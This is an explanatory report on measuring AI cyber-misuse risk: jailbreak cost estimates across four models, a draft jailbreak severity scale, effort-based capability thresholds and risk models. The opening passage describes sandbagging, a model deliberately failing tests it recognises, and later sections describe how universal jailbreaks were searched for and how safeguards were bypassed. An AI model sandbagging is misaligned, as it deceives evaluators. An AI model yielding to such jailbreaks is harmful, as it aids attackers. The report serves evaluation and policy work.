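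A model may also do worse on purpose if it suspects it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model could succeed in 12% of runs but holds back in half of them. Evaluators would measure 6% and place it below a 10% threshold. More attempts would reveal the ability if the model decided separately in each run whether to hold back, but not if it recognized the test and held back every time. The refusals in the gpt-oss study were easy to spot, but a deliberate mistake can look like a real one.

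Sandbagging could make estimates of drift too high or too low. If a new tool made a test look more like ordinary work, the model's score would rise even though it was no more useful to attackers than before. If newer models recognized tests more often, evaluators would underestimate how quickly the danger was growing. Training a model to succeed at the task, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, may bring out some of the hidden ability, but not necessarily all.

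## Two ways of scoring a jailbreak: a price and a severity scale

Elicitation experiments mostly test what a model can do. To get the same help from a deployed product, an attacker also needs a jailbreak. In July 2026, two organizations proposed ways to score jailbreaks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimated the dollar cost of finding one for each of four models. Anthropic drafted a severity scale that grades a jailbreak by what it adds to an attacker's existing tools and how easily people can find and use it. When those tools improve, a model can look worse on price but better on severity, because a jailbreak can become cheaper to find while adding less to what the attacker already has.

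### 1,500 candidates and 360 requests

In FAR.AI's technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Their toolkit contained 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software could combine these blocks in hundreds of millions of ways, and it picked 1,000 combinations largely at random. An experienced tester chose another 500.

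To save money, the researchers tested the candidates in three rounds. A candidate had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. They called a candidate that passed the last round a universal jailbreak for that field.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random candidates | Among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one by random search |
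|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every field. The technical report doesn't support this for biology, where neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for that model.

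Even that result is uncertain, because an automated judge classified the answers as harmful or not, and it probably made the models look somewhat more secure than they were. When people checked 600 answers, mostly from earlier versions of the models, the judge had missed about 24% of the successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. If it missed them evenly, a jailbreak that worked every time in biology would score 67% and fail the 75% test. The misses can't have been quite that even, since the expert's candidates included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for the older Grok 4.3.

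### Where the dollar figure comes from

The headline price is the amount the researchers spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. Multiplying the price by that number gives a total search cost of about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals are similar, so Grok's price is lower mainly because more of the candidates worked.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and many of the 63 may be versions of the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the expected bill for an attacker who tries candidates one at a time and stops at the first success:

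cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried

This attacker screens each candidate on 8 requests and tests the survivors on 103. The second test gives the attacker an 80% chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. The estimated number of candidates tried rises if the successful ones resemble each other, because ten versions of one trick count as one weakness.

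The price depends heavily on the method used to calculate it. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber field, the simple average is $24. The attacker who screens first would expect to pay $206, and one who gives every candidate the full test would pay $954. If a threshold specified an attacker with $500, Grok would cross it under the first two methods but not the third. The models ranked in the same order under every setting the researchers tried, so the prices are more useful for comparing models than for estimating the cost of a real attack.

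The price covers only the charges for using the model, not the work of building the toolkit or the attacker's time. It also falls if a company cuts its prices, even if the safeguards haven't changed. *Risk Under Pressure* proposes measuring how much computation an attack uses instead, which would remove the effect of price cuts but still leave out the labour.

FAR.AI's price measures bypass effort. The judge checked that an answer was specific and relevant to the request, but not that it was correct. A $58 jailbreak might therefore produce instructions that don't work, and finding out whether they work would require a test of the model's abilities.

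### Models that held, and skilled attackers

For a model with no known jailbreak, dividing the spending by the number found would give an infinite price. Timm and colleagues instead estimated an upper limit on how common jailbreaks could be, given that the search found none. If a share *p* of candidates works, the chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so if all 1,000 fail, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 candidates in 1,000 work. The researchers converted a limit of this kind into a minimum expected cost of $14,200.

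That figure depends heavily on how long they searched. Ten times as many failures would have raised it roughly tenfold, even though the model was the same. It is also a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers would spend less than the average. If 0.3% of candidates worked, attackers would try about 330 on average, but one in four would succeed within the first 100.

The lower bound also applies only to this toolkit, which left out the more powerful automated methods. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. Six hours of work by four experts, each charging $500 an hour, would have cost $12,000. FAR.AI tested the same model and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI may have improved the safeguards between the two tests, but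 the difference is a reason not to rely on the bound.

Skill also helped with FAR.AI's own toolkit. About 6% of the random candidates worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's choices. An attacker with that expertise would usually need to try one or two candidates instead of about 16. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number would fall from about 56 to two. The cost would fall by less, because the attacker would still have to confirm that a promising candidate was reliable. The expert had not tailored the choices to any model, so a determined attacker might do better.

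### The dispute behind Anthropic's scale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had got past its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

The company's officials told the administration that the jailbreak was fairly simple and that other models could produce the same results, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more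 than 99% of cases.

The two sides had no agreed measure of how serious the jailbreak was. Security teams have one for software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that any security problem nobody can fully solve needs a standard like this, so that organizations can decide what to fix first.

### Four axes

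Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale between 1 and 3 July 2026. It scores a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | widely available tools can do the same | it greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | how many different attack tasks it works on | a single vulnerability | many targets and types of attack |
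| Ease of weaponization | how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack | skilled prompting and many retries | it works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | how easily an attacker can get the technique | it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | it is already public |

The sum of the four scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding points resembles multiplying, as it does for smart cards.

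A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Without this rule, a famous prompt that unlocked only textbook material could get a high total for being broad, easy and public. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many attack tasks is CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of a database attack that common tutorials already explain is CJS-0.

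Ease of weaponization closely matches exploitation in smart-card scoring, because Anthropic assumes the attacker already has the "recipe", just as ENISA assumes the second attacker has the complete script. Discoverability matches identification. However, easier steps raise a jailbreak's severity score, whereas they lower the score of an attack on a chip.

Discoverability also depends on whether a jailbreak is secret, so the score can change suddenly. A jailbreak that took specialists months to find scores 0, but it gets the full score once someone posts it online. An attack on a chip loses identification points more gradually, as papers, manuals and commercial tools appear.

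FAR.AI's price covers only the part of identification in which someone who already has the toolkit searches for a jailbreak. Reusing a universal jailbreak costs almost nothing, so the price is a poor guide to how far one would spread. Anthropic's scale covers spread better, but its scores for ease and discoverability rely on judgement, whereas FAR.AI can calculate its price from test results.

### Judgement that can only raise the level

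Reviewers may raise the level calculated from the four scores, but not lower it. For example, they may raise it if the jailbreak exposed a critical new flaw in widely deployed software, if the developer can't fix it soon, or if it becomes more dangerous when combined with others.

This rule is useful because a developer grading a jailbreak of its own model has an interest in a low score. A chip maker has a similar interest, but a certification body reviews the result. Anthropic's rule prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then explaining it away.

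However, the four scores also require judgement. A reviewer who wants a lower level can argue that the capability gain is small, and a zero there ends the scoring. To score the gain, the reviewer has to decide which tools count as existing and whether they do the same job. Of the eight models that Anthropic names as able to reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report, five are its own. Nothing suggests that the comparison was wrong, but a company that releases a series of capable models helps set the baseline for judging the next one.

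### Log4Shell before and after

Anthropic illustrates the baseline with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. If someone did the same today, the gain would be zero and the level would be CJS-0, because the baseline has moved now that the flaw is well known and every scanner detects it.

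Log4Shell is an easy case for a moving baseline, because the scanners that lowered its severity score also helped defenders find and fix the flaw, so the danger fell too. If a dangerous laboratory protocol spread online, a jailbreak that produced it would also score lower, because it would add less to what attackers already had. But the danger would remain, because people can't be patched against an infection the way software can be patched against an exploit. Anthropic's scale covers only cybersecurity, and this difference is a good reason not to apply its baseline rule to biology unchanged.

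### Better tools, opposite effects

A smart card's rating gets worse as attack tools improve. Likewise, a better toolkit would lower FAR.AI's price for finding a jailbreak, making the model look less secure.

On Anthropic's scale, a program that makes jailbreaks easier to find or use raises their severity. But a hacking program that achieves the same result without the jailbroken model reduces the capability gain, so the model looks less dangerous.

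The two measures can diverge widely for the group of attackers that needs two years to carry out an attack unaided, or eight months with a model's help. Suppose that two years later, free tools let the group carry out the same attack in seven months without the model, or six with it.

| | Time without the model | Time with the model | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 24 months | 8 months | 16 months |
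| Two years later | 7 months | 6 months | 1 month |

The attack has become easier in terms of effort, because it takes six months instead of eight. But the model now saves the group only one month, so in terms of uplift it has become almost harmless. Both results are correct, because effort measures how soon the group could attack and uplift measures how much difference it would make to take this model away.

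A smart card doesn't score better because other cards are weak, since an attacker usually wants the secret on a particular card. A thief who needs the key from one bank's card gains nothing by breaking another bank's card. But someone who wants working malware can get it from any model that will write it. It therefore makes sense to score an AI jailbreak against a baseline of available tools, but not an attack on a chip.

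### The case for a moving baseline

If attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere, blocking it in one model protects nobody and hinders defenders. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it lets Fable 5 find vulnerabilities that many other models can find, since defenders need to find them too. It still aims to block the automatic writing of exploits. The filter Anthropic added after the Amazon report also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

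CNAS independently reached a similar position. It recommends that the US government judge a jailbreak by its universality, the length of interaction in which it works, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. When judging how dangerous the content is, capabilities that are already available count as low severity. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an ability considered advanced today may later become a routine part of defence. A fixed threshold could then restrict tools that defenders use every day.

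### The case against it

Companies can use a moving baseline to excuse a steady rise in danger. Suppose four companies release equally capable models one after another. The first model gives attackers a large gain, and each later model adds little to what is already available. If the first company withdrew its model, attackers would lose almost nothing, because the other three would remain. Each company could truthfully claim that its own model made little difference, even though the four models together had made attacks much easier.

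Something close to this happened within months. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself, and limited access to trusted defenders. By September, the Chinese company Zhipu AI had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.3 exceptionally capable for an open-weight model.

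Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious attackers can do. Yet under the CJS rules, its release would lower the score of a Fable 5 jailbreak that unlocked only what GLM-5.3 can already do. Anyone who tracked risk by the severity of jailbreaks in Anthropic's models would think risk had fallen, even though attackers had gained a powerful new tool.

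The argument about freely available help is right for a single company but is a poor rule for all companies to follow, as FAR.AI's prices show. An attacker who can choose among several models pays the lowest price, which would be $58 if the four models on the leaderboard were equally useful for an attack. Fixing Grok 4.5 would raise that price to $278, and fixing Gemini 3.1 Pro as well would raise it to more than $14,000. Stronger safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would not raise it until both of those models had improved, but if every company waited for the one with the weakest safeguards, the price would stay at $58.

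FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard for every developer, based on defences that some already use. This would raise the price of jailbreaking the weakest model if they all complied. It wouldn't help with capabilities already available in models that people can download.

Anthropic designed its scale to help developers and governments decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak, so it makes sense to compare what the jailbreak provides with existing tools. The comparison would be more precise if it included a price. Under the current draft, a reviewer has to decide whether an ability counts as widely available if the only other model that has it costs $278 to jailbreak. That is cheap for a criminal gang. A model that costs more than $14,000 to jailbreak is much weaker evidence that blocking the ability would be pointless.

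A developer could also score each jailbreak twice, once against today's tools and once against those of a fixed date. Finding Log4Shell would always count as a large gain over the tools of early December 2021, but as no gain over today's. The fixed-date score would record what the model can do, and the score against today's tools would help the developer decide whether blocking it is worth the burden on defenders.

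## An effort-pegged AI threshold worked through, with the objections

Magic's clause names an attacker, a deadline and a budget, but no success rate that evaluators could check. A clause for the power-station case could be more precise and assume a smaller budget:

*A model crosses the threshold when a programmer with no security training, working for at most 200 hours and spending at most $10,000, has at least a 10% chance of getting it to write code that spreads through the test network and wipes a server.*

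The 200 hours cover only the attacker's own work. A model can keep running when the attacker stops, so the clause also needs a calendar limit, as LPS 1175 limits both the working time and the total length of a test. Ten weeks would be enough for an attacker who works 20 hours a week. The $10,000 covers everything the attacker buys, including computing, accounts and software, at prices on the day of the test. Attackers may use any tool that is public by then, including other AI models.

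The developer must also decide whether to keep the test network's security products up to date. Without updates, the effort the attack takes will almost always fall over time. Updates can raise it again when defenders improve, which brings the test closer to the real danger but makes results from different years harder to compare.

### From recruits to a verdict

The developer starts by recruiting programmers who fit the description. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that measuring how much a model adds to a user's ability to cause harm requires experiments with people, who adapt to the model's suggestions. Zhang notes that the results also depend on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. The developer should therefore publish its selection rules before the first session. These might require at least two years of paid programming work and no job, course or competition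 in security.

As with Magic's clause, 29 participants would all have to fail before the developer could be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 10%. They would need 5,800 hours, or about three person-years, and up to $290,000 for computing and other purchases, compared with $29 million. If one of the 29 succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 15%, so the developer can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. To tolerate one success, the developer would have to plan for 46 participants from the start.

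Specialists then assemble the best public tools and write instructions for them, and every participant gets both. This follows the smart-card assumption that a later attacker has the complete script. Participants use a version of the model that rarely refuses, so their hours measure elicitation effort but not bypass effort.

The budget can also be set in tokens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold for all companies, with a limit of 100 million tokens, fixed software around the model and a number of trials chosen in advance. Success keeps rising with more tokens, so changing the limit changes the threshold. A token limit makes models easy to compare, but a dollar limit follows what attackers can afford, so the developer can keep dollars in the clause and record the tokens in its report.

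A model crosses the lowest threshold if it can complete AISI's 32-step attack on a company network at all. The lower end of the confidence interval for its success rate must be above zero, a requirement meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the result. But with the chosen Clopper–Pearson method, even one success puts the lower end above zero (about 0.3% for one success in ten trials), so a single lucky run can still decide the result.

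Confidence intervals are more useful with a 10% threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 trials. The interval is 3% to 56%, so the model could be on either side of the threshold. Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10, and the lower end of its interval is 26%, which is clearly above the threshold. The policy has to specify in advance how to treat a model like GPT-5.5. Under OpenAI's rule, a developer that can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold treats it as if it has.

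If all the participants fail, the developer knows the model is below the threshold today, but not by how much. To set an end date, it needs to know how much effort would give an attacker a 10% chance of success. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes a method that would help. Testers sort tasks by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rate at each level. The curve usually starts near 100% and falls towards zero. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset rate, such as 10%.

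Repeating this with several budgets would show what extra money buys. In an invented example, the full attack on the test network is level 8, and the tests give these results:

| Budget | Level at which the success rate falls to 10% |
|---|---|
| $2,500 | 4 |
| $5,000 | 5 |
| $10,000 | 6 |

If each doubling of the budget keeps adding one level, reaching level 8 would cost $40,000. This estimate goes two doublings beyond the tests, so it could easily be wrong. If each further doubling added only half a level, it would cost $160,000. A few trials at $20,000 would show whether the trend continues.

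Irregular also notes that different combinations of abilities can make the same attack possible, and a model is dangerous if it has any one of those combinations. The developer therefore needs to know how much effort the easiest combination takes, just as a smart card's score depends on the easiest attack. Irregular's method leaves out jailbreaks, which testers would have to measure separately. It also doesn't determine which level is dangerous, which the clause does by naming the result.

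The published verdict might then be that the threshold was not crossed in December 2026, with an estimated cost of $40,000. It would be valid until December 2027 unless one of the listed events happens first.

### How long the verdict lasts

The end date comes from the same decay rule used for encryption keys. At $40,000, the attack costs four times the attacker's budget, so the cost has to halve twice before the attacker can afford it. If it halves every six months, the verdict holds for 12 months. A verdict that holds for 24 months would require the attack to cost $160,000 today, or 16 times the budget.

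| Cost of the attack today | Cost halves every 6 months | Cost halves every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 12 months | 6 months |
| $160,000 | 24 months | 12 months |
| $2.56 million | 48 months | 24 months |

Estimates of halving times in AI range from just over a month to almost two years, depending on what gets cheaper, so six months is only one plausible figure. Errors in the estimated cost and halving time also combine. If the attack really costs $20,000 and the cost halves every three months, the verdict lasts three months instead of 12. A cautious developer would set the date using the low end of both estimates.

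The rule also assumes that attack costs fall steadily. A newly published program that cut the cost to a tenth overnight would have the same effect as 20 months of decline at the six-month rate. An attack that cost $40,000 at the time of the test would then cost $4,000 or less, and the model would cross the threshold that day. For an attack that cost $160,000, the effect would depend on when the program came out. If it came out right after the test, the cost would fall to $16,000 and the verdict would last four months instead of 24. If it came out more than about four months after the test, the model would cross the threshold immediately.

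Few developers could maintain a margin large enough for such drops, so they also have to be able to react quickly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) simulates a sudden drop in bypass effort, in which a universal jailbreak makes a deployed model's safeguards useless. With the paper's example figures, the risk takes three months to exceed the developer's limit, because each attacker still has a long project to finish. A developer that could repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month would be fast enough.

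The sample clause leaves less time, because an attacker who works 40 hours a week uses up 200 hours in five weeks. A new tool may also make the work faster as well as cheaper.

### When the model supplies the skill

Smart-card evaluators score time and expertise separately, but an AI model can reduce an attacker's need for both at once. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organizations within a month. It concludes that a sophisticated attack no longer implies a sophisticated attacker. If evaluators scored such an attack, the AI model would reduce the points for both expertise and time, and they could not tell how much of the remaining difficulty came from each.

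The sample clause avoids this problem by fixing the person, the hours and the money instead of adding factors together. Testers only have to observe whether the person gets the result.

However, participants can also get expertise from other AI models. Suppose 6 of 40 participants succeed with the tested model, and 5 of 40 succeed in a control group that has every other tool. The attack has become easy, but the tested model makes little difference. The developer would need the control group to know this, and it doubles the cost of the experiment. Under the clause as written, the model might still cross the threshold. To count only the model's own contribution, the developer would have to add a condition about uplift and then choose a baseline.

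### One jailbreak for every attacker

A working prompt takes almost no effort to repeat, unlike an attack on a smart card. If one person spends 200 hours on a method and 1,000 people use it, the average effort is 12 minutes per user.

The clause gives published methods to every participant, but methods for sale need a separate rule. Suppose a skilled group spends $50,000 finding a jailbreak and sells it to 100 buyers for $1,000 each. None of the buyers could have found it on a budget of $10,000, but all of them can afford it, and the group doubles its money. Testers should therefore count the price of a method that is on the market, not the cost of discovering it.

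Clymer and colleagues include such a market in their plan. Their testers may buy jailbreaks on the dark web with the same resources as a novice attacker. The developer also buys jailbreaks that a novice could afford and uses them to improve its filters, which it updates daily. Buying jailbreaks doesn't cover methods that a group shares privately and for free, since there is no price to observe. For those, the developer relies on monitoring how people use the model.

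This problem is worse with published weights, because the developer can't see how people use them, and once one person has removed the refusals and uploaded the result, nobody needs a jailbreak.

### A chip resists, a model helps

A chip maker wants attacks to be difficult, but an AI developer wants its model to be easy to use, and improvements that help ordinary programmers also tend to reduce the effort of getting a dangerous result. A model could get a high score for attacker effort simply because it is weak or awkward to work with, so the score doesn't necessarily suggest good design, as it does for a chip.

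This is a good reason not to treat an effort score as a mark of a model's quality. A capability threshold has the narrower purpose of determining when a model needs stronger safeguards. Safeguards are meant to resist attack, so the comparison with chips works much better for them.

A developer can use the same clause to decide whether a model needs safeguards and whether its safeguards are enough. For instance, participants might reach the 10% success rate after 120 hours with the version that rarely refuses, so the model crosses the threshold and needs safeguards. If the safeguards on the deployed product add 100 hours, the total is 220 hours and the product passes. If someone then publishes a jailbreak that takes an hour to apply, the total drops to 121 hours and the product fails, although the model's abilities haven't changed.

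Clymer and colleagues show how to measure the hours that safeguards add. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and testers try to get answers to them from the protected model. The developer records how many requests each tester has completed after a given time. Banning testers' accounts would interrupt the work, so the developer instead tells testers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team works out the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

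Some developers have instead expressed thresholds as a change in effort. Jackson and colleagues quote another condition in Magic's policy, under which a model is dangerous if it makes finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold for models that doubled productivity in important hacking tasks, but the company later dropped it. These conditions measure what the model contributes, but they can miss gradual change. If each of four successive models made an attack three times cheaper than the one before, the attack's cost would fall 81-fold, but none of the models would meet a tenfold condition measured against its predecessor.

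### Choosing a budget without data

The figures of 200 hours and $10,000 are guesses about real attackers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) explains why better figures are hard to find. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while victims often keep quiet to protect their reputation. As a result, there is little information on how many attackers exist, what their operations cost and how often they fail.

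The choice of budget makes a large difference to when the attack comes within a novice's reach. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with less than $30,000. If the attack costs $40,000 and the cost halves every six months, it falls within a $30,000 budget after two and a half months and within a $10,000 budget after 12 months.

A threshold can still be useful if its budget is uncertain. It has to describe an attacker worth protecting against, but it doesn't have to estimate how many such attackers exist. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* takes a similar approach to the theft of research secrets, matching five levels of security to five levels of attacker without prescribing one level for everyone. The developer should also publish the estimated cost of $40,000, not just the verdict, so that anyone who considers $10,000 too low can work out a new date without repeating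 the test.

### When attackers know a cheaper way

Testers may miss the best way to use a model, as the evaluators of Infineon's chips missed the EUCLEAK attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that the worst behaviour found in a test is only a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and that current tests are generally insufficient to rule out a harmful ability. The $40,000 effort estimate is therefore closer to an upper limit on the cost. This makes the end date the latest reasonable date, and the model may already have crossed the threshold.

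Independent teams can reduce this uncertainty. If one team estimates $40,000 and another finds a way to do it for $15,000, the developer has to use the lower figure, and the verdict lasts 3.5 months instead of 12. The gap also shows how much the result depends on the testers. If a third team with different methods can't improve on $15,000, that estimate becomes more credible.

The testers' incentives matter too. Clymer and colleagues want to hire people for their record of defeating safeguards, pay them large sums for succeeding, and exclude anyone with a stake in the company. They also want testing to continue throughout the model's deployment and some testers to search for months.

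None of this proves that $15,000 is the minimum, but every threshold that relies on testing has the same uncertainty, including one based on a benchmark score. An effort-pegged threshold at least records how hard the testers tried.

### When the model can't be withdrawn

If the verdict on a hosted model expires, the developer can add safeguards or restrict access the same day. The developer can't do either for weights that people have downloaded, so the verdict at release has to hold for as long as attackers might want to use them.

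The cost required today depends heavily on the halving time. Suppose the attack must remain unaffordable for five years to an attacker whose budget stays at $10,000. If cheaper hardware is the only improvement and costs halve every 23 months, the attack must cost at least $61,000 today. If better technique shortens the halving time to eight months, it must cost at least $1.8 million, and at six months it must cost about $10 million. A developer could test directly at $61,000, but at $10 million it would have to extrapolate from much smaller budgets.

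In the developer's defence, attackers will probably move on to better models well before five years are up. If another open-weight model offers the same help within a year, the first developer's verdict only has to hold for that year, and $40,000 is enough if the halving time is six months. But this argument has the same weakness as a moving baseline, because it relies on someone else releasing the dangerous model first.

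### Expected harm as the alternative

An effort-pegged threshold tells a developer who could carry out an attack, but not how many people would try or how much damage they would do. Risk models attempt to answer those questions too. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a model of this kind describes plausible paths from an AI capability to real harm, then assigns probabilities and consequences to each step. In the version that Anterola and colleagues use, the expected harm from one type of attack in a year is

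*E*[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The model's contribution is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

Murray and colleagues, several of them at SaferAI, built nine such models for cyberattacks, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They needed data on attacks without AI, a breakdown of each attack into steps, and estimates of how much an AI model with a given benchmark score would improve each step. For one ransomware scenario, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For the other scenarios, they used a language model to simulate experts.

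The results suggested that the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts estimated a much larger increase than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, but consider the models useful for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree.

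The models also depend on benchmarks that soon become too easy for AI systems. The estimates for 2025 assumed a system that solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best score was about 93%. Effort doesn't have the same limit, because the effort needed to complete a task can keep falling after an AI system can complete every task in the set.

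Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that researchers can update as evidence arrives. Their phishing example connects factors such as how well an AI model writes and how well email filters work to the chance that an employee opens a malicious message. Such a network can combine test results, incident reports and expert opinion, and it can show which change would increase the risk most. But someone has to keep adding new evidence and regularly review the network's structure. The phishing network is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning test results into probabilities.

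They also criticize thresholds that divide models into safe and dangerous with a single cut-off. This criticism applies to the sample clause, which gives the same verdict for an attack costing $10,100 and one costing $10 million. Publishing the estimated cost solves most of this problem. A risk model can also hide important differences if readers see only its final figure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes the lack of specific guidance on how to present risk estimates usefully without reducing them to a simple score too early.

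Anterola and colleagues calculated a limit on access. They started from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, and assumed values for how much AI would add to that cost and how much each form of release would expose the model to attackers. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have through a public service. With the low end of the cybercrime estimate, $100 billion, the limit would be about 7.5%. They describe the assumed values as illustrative. For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to propose any number.

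### Effort as an input to a risk model

Effort estimates could replace some of these assumptions. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to a model's abilities, but suggest that a later version of their analysis could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Testing how much effort a bypass takes would help estimate that chance. The effort needed to elicit the model's abilities could help estimate the number of attempts. An attacker who works 1,800 hours a year can make nine attempts if each takes 200 hours, and 18 if AI halves the time.

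The model Clymer and colleagues propose already uses effort this way. Experts estimate how long attackers are willing to work and how their chance of success grows with time. The model then adds the hours or days that attackers lose to refusals, filters and bans in safeguard tests, so an attacker has to work longer to reach the same chance of success.

Suppose, in a simplified example with invented numbers, that 20 novices start working on an attack each year. Without safeguards, they need 60 days to have a 10% chance of success, and 30% of them are willing to work that long. That gives 20 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.6 successful attacks a year. If the safeguards add 40 days and only 10% of the novices are willing to work for 100 days, the number falls to 0.2. A universal jailbreak would remove the extra 40 days, and the number would eventually return to 0.6.

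Tests can measure the 60 and the 40 days, but experts still have to estimate the number of novices and their persistence, so the figure of 0.2 attacks a year is much less certain than the measured delay. Effort is therefore a better trigger for safeguards, while a risk model is better for choosing the budget in the clause. Anterola and colleagues similarly separate the trigger from the risk estimate. Their minimum threshold depends on whether a model completes the network attack within the token limit, and would stay the same if their estimates of harm changed.
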